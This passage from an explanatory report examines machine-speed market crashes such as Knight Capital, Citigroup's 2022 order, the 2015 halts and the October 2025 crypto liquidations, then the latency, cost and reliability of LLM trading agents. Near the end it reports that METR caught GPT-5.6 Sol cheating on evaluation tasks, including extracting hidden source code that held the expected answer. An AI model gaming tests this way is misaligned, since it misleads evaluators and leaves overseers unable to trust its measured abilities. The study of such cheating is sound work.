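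Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of other stock by mistake. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of trading while the price moved by over 10 per cent.

Staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw large holdings build up in one account. The monitoring software did not display the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind in the heavy trading. While the orders continued, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated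 Power Peg on those servers too.

The account had a $2 million limit. At that morning's average pace, Knight would have passed it in less than a second, but the firm had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build them. A shutdown on SMARS would have left the firm with a small loss and as much time as it needed to find the fault. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the broker rule.

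Knight's losses did not depend on feedback between firms. Its program did not even account for its own completed trades, so the losses grew steadily instead of accelerating. With that kind of error, each minute of delay costs about as much as the last, so a quick response matters even without feedback.

Ten years later, Citigroup's controls stopped most of a much larger mistake. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at its London-based securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British regulator responsible for the firm's soundness, gives the times to the second.

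The trader typed 58 million into the field for units of an index instead of the field for dollars. One unit was worth about $7,684. The trader then checked another field, which should have shown the units multiplied by their price, but its data feed had failed, so the software used minus one as the price. The field displayed minus 58 million, which was the number the trader expected. A window of 711 warnings appeared, with 18 visible at a time, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling through the rest.

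Some of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, says that Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order and let $189 billion through to a selling algorithm. The Prudential Regulation Authority puts the amount let through at $196 billion. Checks inside the algorithm suspended another $163 billion. One of them stopped sales of any share whose price had moved 15 per cent until staff allowed them to resume. Together, these automatic controls stopped more than nine-tenths of the order, and Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares.

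The trader stopped the rest of the order by hand. Orders began to enter the algorithm at 8:56:40. At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check a junior colleague's work and saw a large, fast-growing negative position where there should have been a positive one. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the order and succeeded at 9:10:30. Stopping it took just under 14 minutes, and more than ten of those passed before the trader noticed that anything was wrong. Throughout that time, Citigroup was selling about $100 million of shares a minute.

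The monitoring staff did worse. The desk watching the algorithm that morning was covering for colleagues on leave, and it passed on none of the 284 alerts it received. Its staff searched the newswires for the cause of the price moves in Europe. A second monitoring team emailed at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

Prices reacted much faster than any of them. Cyprus Mail's *Brief crash hits European stocks in holiday thinned trading* (2022) reports that an index of 600 European companies fell more than two percentage points in about two minutes. The Stockholm index fell as much as 8 per cent, then recovered most of the loss. Bloomberg reported that Nasdaq Nordic saw no reason to cancel trades. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of an order for about nine years, and the same block in London would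 have rejected the whole order before anybody had to notice it.

### False news

Trading programs can act as quickly on a false report as on a true one. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell about 1 per cent within minutes and recovered within a few more, once AP had denied the story. The speed of the fall suggests that headline-scanning programs were among the first sellers, but people read the message too, and other programs would have reacted to the falling price alone.

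Hoaxes moved markets long before trading was automated. Danielsson recalls a fraud of 1814, in which a man in uniform arrived in Dover with news that Napoleon was dead, and London prices rose until the truth came out. Automation lets traders act on a report sooner, but it does much less to speed up checking, because someone still has to find out whether the event happened. The false report about the White House in 2013 was easy to disprove, and checking it took minutes.

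Competition encourages firms to trade before checking their information. In the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), a conference transcript, the economist Thierry Foucault describes a choice between trading quickly on imprecise information and trading more slowly on precise information. Algorithms make the quick option cheaper. They also reduce the reward for careful research, because the price already reflects much of the news by the time the researcher trades. Foucault fears that people will do less research as a result. If he is right, fewer investors will have a well-founded estimate of a share's value when a false report lowers its price.

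### Halts that got in one another's way

The new share-market rules were first seriously tested on 24 August 2015. Prices were already falling before the market opened, and trading in the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the 2010 crash, stopped at 9:25 a.m. because the price had reached its limit of 5 per cent below the previous close. *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) is the SEC staff's study of that morning, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints its main figures.

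SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2 per cent down at 9:30 and was 7.8 per cent down by 9:35. By 9:40 it was back above its opening price. More than a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 fell at least 10 per cent below their previous close in the first fifteen minutes. Sellers were unusually active, and there were few buy orders to match. For the biggest companies, the number of shares on offer near the current price was more than 70 per cent below normal, and for exchange-traded funds it was over 90 per cent below.

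A 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 should have halted the whole market for 15 minutes, but the halt did not happen. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opened many shares late because its staff help set opening prices on volatile days. By 9:35 it had opened only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies it lists. The official index generally uses prices from each company's main exchange, so it still used Friday's closing prices for the rest. As a result, the index showed a maximum fall of 5.2 per cent, too small to trigger the halt, although SPY and the E-mini had lost 7 per cent or more.

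Automatic halts stopped trading in single securities 1,278 times on August 24, 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, a category made up mostly of funds like SPY. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but they could not do this with confidence when many of those shares had not opened for trading. That cannot be the full explanation, because a fund tracking Nasdaq companies also swung wildly although all Nasdaq shares had opened on time. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the pauses resulted from a jump in trading volume together with a withdrawal of offers to buy and sell.

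Restarting trading was harder than halting it. NYSE Arca, the group's electronic exchange, limited how far the price in a reopening auction could move from the last price. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that this slowed the rebound and left many orders unfilled. A fund whose price had wrongly dropped 30 per cent might need several auctions, with a pause before each, to recover. The ICI, a trade body for investment funds, thought the halt rules had worked and blamed exchanges for using different rules to reopen. It had an interest in clearing the funds of blame, but the unfilled orders support its argument.

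*US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015), written for the fund manager BlackRock, called for common rules across shares, funds, futures and options. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* set out the exchange's own fixes: wider limits on reopening prices, halts that extend automatically, and an end to stop orders.

The prospect of a halt may make investors sell sooner. If they expect trading to stop, those who want to sell have a reason to do so first, and their sales push the price towards the limit that triggers the halt. China introduced market-wide breakers at the start of 2016, and The TRADE reports that they suspended trading on their first day. Chinese regulators dropped them within the week. Shares were already weak, so the episode does not prove that the breakers caused the selling, but it suggests a risk in setting limits that an ordinary bad day can reach.

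### A market without a common halt

Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on many exchanges, with no authority that can pause them all. On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump announced a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese imports, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Bitcoin fell more than 14 per cent, from $122,574 to a low of $104,783, according to *Billions in liquidations* by the crypto asset manager CoinShares.

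Borrowing turned the news into a cascade of forced sales. A trader who puts up $10 and borrows $90 to buy $100 of Bitcoin loses the whole $10 if the price falls by 10%. To protect the loan, the exchange automatically sells the Bitcoin before the price falls that far, which traders call a liquidation. Each forced sale lowers the price a little and brings the next borrower closer to liquidation. In the growth formula, the gain depends on how many borrowers are near their limit and how few buyers are waiting, and the delay is the time the exchange's software takes to sell.

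*How $3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds*, by Amberdata, which sells crypto data, counts $9.89 billion of liquidations in 14 hours. Of that, $6.93 billion came within 40 minutes, including $3.21 billion in the worst minute. CoinShares gives a total of $19 billion. Both companies count the full size of the positions that exchanges closed, including the borrowed part, so neither figure measures what traders lost.

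People could do little in that worst minute, and market makers had pulled back. Some observers blamed the market makers, while others said they were managing risk in the ordinary way and had no duty to keep a market stable. White, who writes a newsletter on the crypto industry, reports both views and notes that there was no systemwide pause in which buyers could return. On the exchange Binance, the price of one token, Cosmos, briefly fell from $3.90 to a tenth of a cent. The price bands on US shares exist to prevent such trades.

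Crypto exchanges have their own emergency measure, auto-deleveraging. When forced sales cannot cover borrowers' losses, the exchange closes the positions of traders on the winning side. This protects the exchange but does not slow price movements. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* considers it better for an exchange than defaulting, but points out that it adds a risk for traders. Someone who bet on a fall to insure other holdings can lose that insurance while prices are still falling.

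The crash began with real news, so part of the fall was justified and there was no reason for prices to recover fully. Nobody can say how much a trading pause would have reduced the fall. The forced sales are the strongest reason to think a pause would have helped, because borrowers could have used the time to add money and avoid liquidation. Reverre, writing for the London Stock Exchange Group, argues that such sales add stress at the wrong moment.

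### Whether breakdowns have become rarer

There is no agreed way to count flash crashes, because the count depends on how far a price must fall and how soon it must recover. Moise and Flaherty counted two related events, trading pauses and cancelled trades, before and after the price bands began. Pauses in Tier 1 shares became much less frequent than under the simpler system of 2010, and occurred on only 18 per cent of days during the plan's second phase in 2014. Pauses in Tier 2 shares became more frequent, and occurred every day during that phase.

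The figures for cancelled trades show no improvement. Cancellations fell during the first phase of the plan, but they also fell in Tier 2, where the bands did not yet apply. In the second phase, when the bands covered everything, cancellations were more common than under the earlier system. The data combine clearly mistaken trades with those that exchanges cancelled for other reasons, so this is a rough measure.

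Pauses are an equally imperfect guide, since an exchange can produce more of them by narrowing the bands. Moise and Flaherty found, however, that prices usually moved back inside the old band after a pause. This suggests that many pauses interrupted a brief shortage of orders rather than a lasting change in value, and it is good evidence that such shortages were still common in smaller shares four years after the crash. Crashes of the whole market are too rare for a few months of data to reveal a trend.

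Evidence from crypto suggests the opposite. Bebnev (2025), in *Crypto's biggest crash yet wasn't a failure, but proof the system works*, notes that the October liquidations came less than a month after another large wave, of $3.62 billion. CoinShares describes the October wave as nine times the size of the one in February 2025. But two or three events cannot establish a rate either, and a market with more borrowed money will have larger liquidations however fast its software is.

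### Manageable, but on what conditions?

Bebnev's title states the optimistic reading most boldly, but share markets offer better support for it. After 2010, programs kept trading far faster than anyone could follow, yet the worst breakdowns ended within minutes or stayed largely within one firm. Knight's mistake cost the firm a fortune but did not bring down the market. Citigroup's mistake moved indices across Europe for a few minutes. On 24 August 2015, SPY was recovering ten minutes after the opening, even though the market-wide halt had not been triggered.

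The pessimistic reading is that machine-speed trading is manageable only where an exchange can halt trading for everyone at once. The best example is what happened in crypto markets in October 2025. If one crypto exchange pauses alone, its customers are stuck while prices keep moving elsewhere, so each exchange has a reason to stay open. US share exchanges avoid this problem because a pause in one share applies on all of them.

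The pessimists are closer to the truth, but their condition for a successful stop needs correcting. A stop worked when someone controlled every route to the market for the orders it was meant to stop, had set the limit beforehand, and accurately measured whether trading had crossed it. Knight and Citigroup needed a limit on their own orders before they left the firm, not a halt of the whole market, and a firm can impose such a limit without anyone's permission. In August 2015, the exchanges had all the power they needed to stop trading but still did harm because they had not agreed how to restart it.

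Even a well-designed halt only gives traders more time to react. That helps when there are buyers who need a few minutes to check whether a price is wrong, as there were in 2010. But if investors are selling because they must repay loans, they will still be selling when trading resumes, and those who need cash sooner may sell other assets in the meantime. Danielsson also lists circuit breakers among the market mechanisms that can amplify disruption when fast AI agents interact with them.

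## How long LLM agents take to act, and what each action costs

The trading programs in the crashes described so far followed rules that people had worked out beforehand, whereas an LLM agent does much of its research and reasoning after the news arrives. Wang and Saxena measured 240 seconds for one decision by TradingAgents, the most widely used academic design. A high-frequency trader could act more than two million times in that period.

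This delay rules out some kinds of crash. LLM agents may still be fast enough to cause a cascade, because the delay has several sources and an agent's owner can avoid most of them.

### Where the time goes

An LLM handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It takes in the input first, then produces its output one token after another, because each token depends on those before it. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) gives a simple model of the time an agent needs:

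φ + o/ρ + Σ(ℓ × n)

Here φ is the wait for the first token, o is the number of output tokens, and ρ is the number of tokens the model generates per second. The last term covers tools such as web searches. For each tool, ℓ is the time one call takes and n is the number of calls. Suppose the first token takes one second, the model generates 500 tokens at 50 per second, and the agent makes two searches of two seconds each. The step takes 15 seconds, including 10 seconds generating those tokens.

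Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which adds to the wait. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has five settings for how much it reasons. The measurements below come from the *GPT-6 Astra* page by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The score is the company's index of general ability.

| Reasoning effort | Wait before the answer begins | Time per benchmark task | Score | Output tokens for the whole benchmark |
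|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 seconds | 3.1 minutes | 43 | 10.3 million |
| Medium | 6 seconds | 6.6 minutes | 52 | 18.2 million |
| High | 37 seconds | 8.0 minutes | 55 | 25.6 million |
| Extra high | 97 seconds | 9.4 minutes | 55 | 32.3 million |
| Maximum | 200 seconds | 19.2 minutes | 57 | 54.3 million |

The model writes 45 to 49 tokens a second on every setting, so the wait depends on how much it reasons. Medium effort scores five points lower on the index than maximum effort but gives the answer more than three minutes sooner, so many owners would choose medium effort in a falling market.

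Estimates of how much of an agent's time goes on tools vary, mainly because researchers timed different kinds of work. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, measured ten applications and found that in five of them, tools and other software took at least as much time as the model. An agent that operated a desktop computer spent over 70 per cent of its time on the desktop itself, and a research agent spent 90 per cent running experiments. Park, Kondrashov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, found that tools took between 13 and 48 per cent of the time, and the software that controls the agent took up to 9 per cent more.

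By contrast, *DynAMO* (2026), a study of agents for industrial maintenance, found that the model and its coordination took about 91 per cent of the time and tools took 9 per cent. But the researchers had added artificial tool delays of 0.8 to 2.5 seconds per call. In the system described in *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026), a call to the model took about 3 seconds and a Google search took about 80 seconds, because the search included opening and reading several pages.

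A trading agent could fall at either end of this range, because fetching a price takes very little time but checking a rumour may mean reading several websites. An agent that checks the news before selling is slower than one that doesn't, so its owner gets a worse price if the news is true.

Some calls also take far longer than others. On a set of hard web-research questions, *SPORK* (2026) reports a median of 1.19 seconds per tool call, but one call in twenty took 70 seconds or more. If an agent makes ten calls and the delays are independent, it has a 40 per cent chance of at least one wait that long. Agents reacting to the same headline will therefore finish at different times, which spreads their orders out a little. Running calls in parallel would only sometimes reduce the delay, because in two other sets of tasks only 15 to 25 per cent of calls could overlap with the previous one.

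An agent repeats this cycle of reasoning and tool use until it has finished. Each time, it sends the model everything that has happened so far, so the input grows with every step. Servers can cache, or store, their work on the earlier input and process only what is new. Chang and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reused up to 99 per cent of its input through caching, while a research agent that kept rearranging its notes reused 1 per cent or less.

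Starting an agent takes 31 to 48 per cent of the total time for coding tasks, about as much as the model's reasoning, according to *AgentCgroup* (2026). An agent already running when the news breaks avoids this delay.

Waiting for approval seems to delay only a small fraction of the tool calls made by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. *TraceLab* (2026) covers 253,391 of these calls and compares how long each one took with how long the tool was running. The median gap was 0.13 seconds, but one call in a hundred had a gap of 10 seconds or more. The researchers suspect that the long gaps come from commands that needed approval from a person or a program. Agents that deal with outsiders wait much longer. In the commercial systems that Chang and colleagues observed, sessions often paused for minutes or hours between steps.

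Consulting other agents adds whole cycles to the time an agent takes to act. In the coding tasks, handing a job to a second agent took about 18 seconds on average. TradingAgents imitates an investment firm, with analysts, researchers and risk managers who debate before a trader decides. The analysts could work at the same time, but each reply in a debate has to wait for the previous one.

The last source of delay is queueing. Park and colleagues ran 32 agents with long histories on a single Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI. Memory ran short, the processor handled a median of 22 requests at once, and the slowest 5 per cent of requests waited at least 7.9 seconds before the model started processing them. A market shock could cause the same congestion on a larger scale if many owners' agents called the same provider in the same minute. That would slow down LLM agents trying to sell,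 but also any trying to buy.

### Agents, programs and people on one scale

Wang and Saxena compare their measurement with published figures for other kinds of trading, which are in the first four rows below. The times for people and institutions come from the episodes in earlier sections.

| Who or what | Time to act |
|---|---|
| High-frequency trading program | Under 0.0001 seconds |
| Other trading algorithms | Under 0.1 seconds |
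| System that trades within the day | About 1 second |
| System that holds for days | About 10 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra beginning one answer | 3 to 200 seconds |
| Citigroup's trader in 2022, from noticing the mistaken order to cancelling it | About 3.5 minutes |
| TradingAgents making one decision | More than 4 minutes |
| Market makers in 2010, from pausing to trading again | Up to about 15 minutes |
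| Authorities responding to a financial crisis | Days to weeks |

The 240 seconds is the median of five complete runs. Wang and Saxena call it a lower bound because they used the smallest model that TradingAgents supports and the shortest chain of reasoning. The bound applies only to that software on an ordinary service, since an LLM agent that sends one prompt to one model can have an answer in a few seconds. The simulated traders in their main experiment also decide from one prompt, yet they are given the delay of the whole TradingAgents team. Wang and Saxena also tried a delay of 60 seconds, which is probably still slow for such a simple agent.

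The comparison with trading programs is also a little unfair to the agents, because an agent's four minutes include its research, while a program's tenth of a second leaves out the weeks people spent devising its strategy. That difference matters for judging intelligence but not for judging a cascade, where only the time between an event and the response counts.

As the table shows, Citigroup's trader took about as long to cancel the order after noticing the problem as TradingAgents takes to reach one decision. A supervisor who is already watching can therefore step in after roughly one round of such agents' trading. But the whole episode, including the time before the trader noticed, lasted almost 14 minutes, or three and a half rounds. In that time, a disturbance would grow to four times its size with a feedback gain of 1.5, and to 47 times with a gain of 3. People can react in time to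 agents of this speed only if someone is watching, whereas high-frequency traders are too fast even for someone who is.

### Many slow agents at once

A population's throughput is its number of agents divided by the time each one takes to make a decision. Four hundred agents that each take 240 seconds complete 1.7 decisions a second. Anthropic has given a figure of about 30,000 agents working at a time. Still taking 240 seconds each, that many agents would complete 125 decisions a second.

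High throughput finishes a job sooner only if the agents can divide the work. Some software projects can be divided this way. The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the Rust programming language took 11 days with about 50 agent workflows. If the work divided perfectly, a single workflow would have needed about 550 days. But some parts of such a project have to wait for others, so the real saving was probably smaller.

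Selling shares is easier to split among many agents than almost any other job. Agents acting for 400 investors don't have to coordinate, share files or wait for one another's results. If they all decide to sell at about the same time, their combined sales can arrive faster than buyers can absorb them, as in the earlier example.

Running many agents at once also requires hardware. At the density that Park and colleagues tested, 400 agents would occupy 13 processors and 30,000 would need just under a thousand. They used a fairly small model and very long histories, and a larger model would need more processors. Agents need more memory than chatbots because the server has to hold each agent's long history. With 25 gigabytes of memory, the same model could serve about 176 ordinary requests at once but only 40 from agents. These limits would matter to someone planning to run millions of agents,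 but they wouldn't prevent someone from running the few hundred that could disturb a thinly traded share.

### What a decision costs

Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those rates, if a trading agent reads 20,000 tokens of news, prices and instructions and writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and orders, the decision costs 12 cents, with 8 cents for input and 4 cents for output.

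A US trading day lasts six and a half hours, or 97.5 cycles of 240 seconds. Four hundred agents, each deciding once per cycle, would make 39,000 decisions a day at a total cost of $4,680, or $11.70 per agent. If each agent managed 300 shares worth $100 each, its reasoning would cost nearly 10 per cent of the holding over a year of 250 trading days. Few investors would pay that, so at these prices, agents that decide this often are too expensive for small accounts.

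Cost offers much less protection when the agents only need to react to news. An ordinary program can watch the news for almost nothing and call the LLM only when a headline mentions the company. If each of the 400 agents then makes one decision, the total cost is $48, and together they control $12 million of shares.

The strongest models cost more. GPT-6 Astra launched at $10 and $50, which raises the price of the same decision to $0.30. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November 2026 at $8 and $40, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a page in a software directory. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* confirms the 20 per cent cut. At those prices, the decision costs $0.24 and the day's trading by 400 agents costs $9,360.

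Caching lowers this cost. With GPT-6.2 Astra, input that the server has already stored costs $0.40 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal rate. If 18,000 of the agent's 20,000 input tokens are the same as four minutes earlier, the decision costs about 11 cents, including the extra charge for storing the new tokens.

Caching matters more for an agent that works in steps, because the agent pays for its growing history again at every step. If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 before each further call to the model, it reads 190,000 tokens over ten calls, of which only 28,000 are new. At $4 per million tokens, the input costs $0.76 without caching. It costs about $0.20 with the 90 per cent discount on stored tokens and the 25 per cent surcharge for storing them, both of which Artificial Analysis lists. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, OpenAI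 also doubles its input price and raises its output price by half for requests of more than 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic's Claude models keep the same price at any length.

Faster service also costs more. TrustList lists OpenAI's fast mode at twice the standard rate. OpenAI's quickest service, Ultrafast, costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from March. An owner who wants quicker reactions also pays for more decisions. Four hundred agents that use Ultrafast and decide every 60 seconds would cost about $112,000 a day, twelve times as much as the same agents on standard service deciding every 240 seconds. From March they would cost about $225,000 a day. A trading firm might pay that for a large position, but small investors have good reason to choose slower agents or ones that run only when there is news.

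Token charges can also be a small part of the cost. Chang and colleagues estimate that renting computers for experiments accounted for over 99 per cent of the cost per request for the research agent that spent most of its time running them.

### Whether finished tasks are getting cheaper

The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a finished task, because models differ in how many tokens they use and how often they succeed. If an attempt costs $0.12 and half of all attempts fail, each success costs $0.24 on average, not counting any damage the failures cause.

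OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, cost two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. A job therefore cost less on Astra only if it took less than 40 per cent as many tokens. But the price of getting the highest score on Artificial Analysis's index fell, because Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40 per cent of Fable's cost per task.

In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The 20 per cent price cut explains only a small part of that saving, so the new model must have used well under half as many tokens, assuming the same mix of input and output. On another of the company's tests, it wrote 22 per cent fewer tokens, which together with the price cut makes the output about 38 per cent cheaper. The saving might therefore be a third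 or two-thirds, depending on the work. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also claims generally that both models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, but all these figures come from the company that sells the models.

The price of a given standard of work seems to be falling. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of the two new models, outscored GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's test of everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost. The same may not be true of the best available work, since each increase in effort improves results less. Going from extra high to maximum effort on GPT-6 Astra uses 68 per cent more output tokens and adds two points to its score.

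That distinction matters little for most uses, but traders compete with one another. An analysis that was good enough last year may earn nothing once everyone has it, so firms may spend their savings on faster service or on longer reasoning, which is slower. Investors who only want a machine to read the news and decide whether to sell will pay less, and theirs is the group likely to grow as prices fall.

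### Ways round the delay

Faster hardware is the most direct way to speed up agents. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, Er (2026), writing for Cerebras, reports that the company's chips run GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 output tokens a second, about 16 times GPT-6 Astra's usual 46. At that maximum speed, GPT-5.6 Sol would write 2,000 tokens in under 3 seconds, compared with about 43 seconds for Astra. Only selected customers had access at first.

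Generating text faster doesn't shorten the wait for tools. Suppose a decision takes 240 seconds and the model's part becomes 16 times as fast. If tools took 9 per cent of the original time, as in *DynAMO*, the decision would now take about 35 seconds. If they took 48 per cent, the highest share that Park and colleagues found, it would still take about two minutes. To go much below that, the owner would need faster tools or fewer of them.

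Shared caches can make agents' tools faster. In a commercial search application, Chang and colleagues found that repeated queries accounted for 67 per cent of all search calls. Storing the results for reuse cut total search time by 19 per cent. But trading agents that reuse the same stored answer will also share any mistake in it.

Agents that act through a screen, by moving a pointer and clicking, could speed up the most. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes for a typical task in one test of computer use, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A trading agent can skip the pointing and clicking if its broker accepts orders directly from software.

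Smaller models are faster and cheaper. Developers often make them by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one's answers. But TradingAgents took more than 240 seconds even with the smallest model it supports, so most of the saving would have to come from cutting the number of steps. A single small model with a short prompt could probably decide within a few seconds, but without the debate and risk managers that might have prevented a bad trade.

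An agent can avoid the delay most completely by writing an ordinary program. An LLM may take ten minutes to write and test a rule such as "sell if the price falls 2 per cent within a minute", but the rule then runs in microseconds without calling the model again. The agent still takes minutes to change its strategy, but its orders go out as quickly as those of any other trading program.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes research in which LLMs search for profitable trading signals and express them as formulas or code. Wang and Saxena examined the published code of seven systems and found two that run the model's programs directly on the owner's computer, with no protective barrier. Those programs choose or analyse shares. As released, none of the seven can send an order to a broker, but a developer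 could add that connection.

An agent can react at machine speed without writing a program. It can leave a stop order with a broker, so that it has already made the slow decision when trouble starts.

Fast trading programs with bad rules are a familiar danger, and existing remedies, such as a broker's limit on order size, work the same way whether a person or an LLM wrote the program. But LLMs let more people have such programs. Knight Capital employed programmers and still lost $460 million to an untested piece of old code. Investors who can't read code may soon own trading programs that nobody has reviewed, and many of those programs could contain the same rule because the same model wrote them.

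### When slowness helps

An agent's delay protects a market against cascades that need several rounds, provided that somebody uses the time to respond. At 240 seconds per round and a gain of 1.1, a disturbance grows by only 40 per cent in the 14 minutes that Citigroup's trader needed, which buyers and supervisors can cope with. If faster hardware shortens each round to 35 seconds, 24 rounds fit into the same 14 minutes and the disturbance grows almost tenfold, even if the agents' judgement is no worse and the people watching them react just as quickly.

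Slowness doesn't protect against a large first round of orders, such as hundreds of agents selling on the same headline. Supervisors have four minutes before the orders arrive, but they can use that time only if they know that the agents have read the headline and what they are likely to do. They can't learn this from the price until the selling starts.

The protection also disappears wherever the LLM has delegated its decision to a faster program or a standing order. An owner may have set this up without telling anyone, so a regulator who knows that a firm uses LLM agents still doesn't know how fast the firm can trade.

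Delay can make a crash worse if the slow agents are the buyers. In the earlier invented example, buyers repair half of any price fall every ten minutes, and selling agents that take ten minutes to decide have a gain of exactly 1, just low enough to prevent a cascade. If slow LLM agents replaced those buyers and took twenty minutes to repair the same half, the gain would rise to 1.4, and the sellers' ten-minute delay would no longer be long enough to prevent a cascade.

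## How often LLM agents fail, and whether they fail together

The organisations in Critch's story finish projects that take months, such as building factories, with nobody checking their work. An agent that often makes mistakes would not finish such a project. Agents can crash a market with much less skill if many of them make the same mistake at about the same time. The similarity of their errors can therefore matter more than how often each one errs.

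### Why long tasks go wrong

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, the agent completes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it completes a 100-step task 90 per cent of the time and a 1,000-step task 37 per cent of the time. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

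The formula overstates how often agents fail when they can notice and repair their mistakes. An agent with a 1 per cent error rate that repairs nine errors in ten does as well as one with a 0.1 per cent error rate that repairs none. Programming suits this kind of repair because a failed test reveals the mistake and the agent can rewrite the code, whereas a payment or share sale is harder to reverse.

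An agent also has to recognise the error, and rereading its own work may not be enough. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had a single agent revise its answers to questions about common misconceptions over three rounds, and its accuracy fell from 76 to 67 per cent. They worked mainly with a small model from 2024, and the agent gained no new information between rounds, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can run a test or look something up.

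### What a time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how well agents perform on long tasks. It gives agents more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them too. It then fits a curve for each agent showing how the chance of success falls as the time a person needs to do the task rises. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

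A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. The horizon measures an agent's reliability by how difficult a task it can manage. How quickly horizons lengthen from one model to the next measures the speed of AI progress.

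METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates are nearer four months. Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) has a 50 per cent horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its tests contained too few tasks that hard. METR (2026) had noted in January that the latest models could do most of them.

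The 80 per cent horizon is much shorter. The first published estimate for Opus 4.5, in December 2025, was 27 minutes. If errors occurred at a constant rate per hour of work, as in the pⁿ formula, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent one, or roughly an hour and a half. So the model failed short tasks more often than a constant error rate would predict, even though it could complete some much longer ones.

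METR's results for GPT-5 show the same pattern. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again helps only on the tasks with mixed results.

METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon, although a bank or an exchange would care more about that figure. Measuring it would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result.

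Cheating makes the scores harder to interpret. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts cheating attempts, so any single number would be misleading.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Comparisons with early models make progress look smoother than it was.

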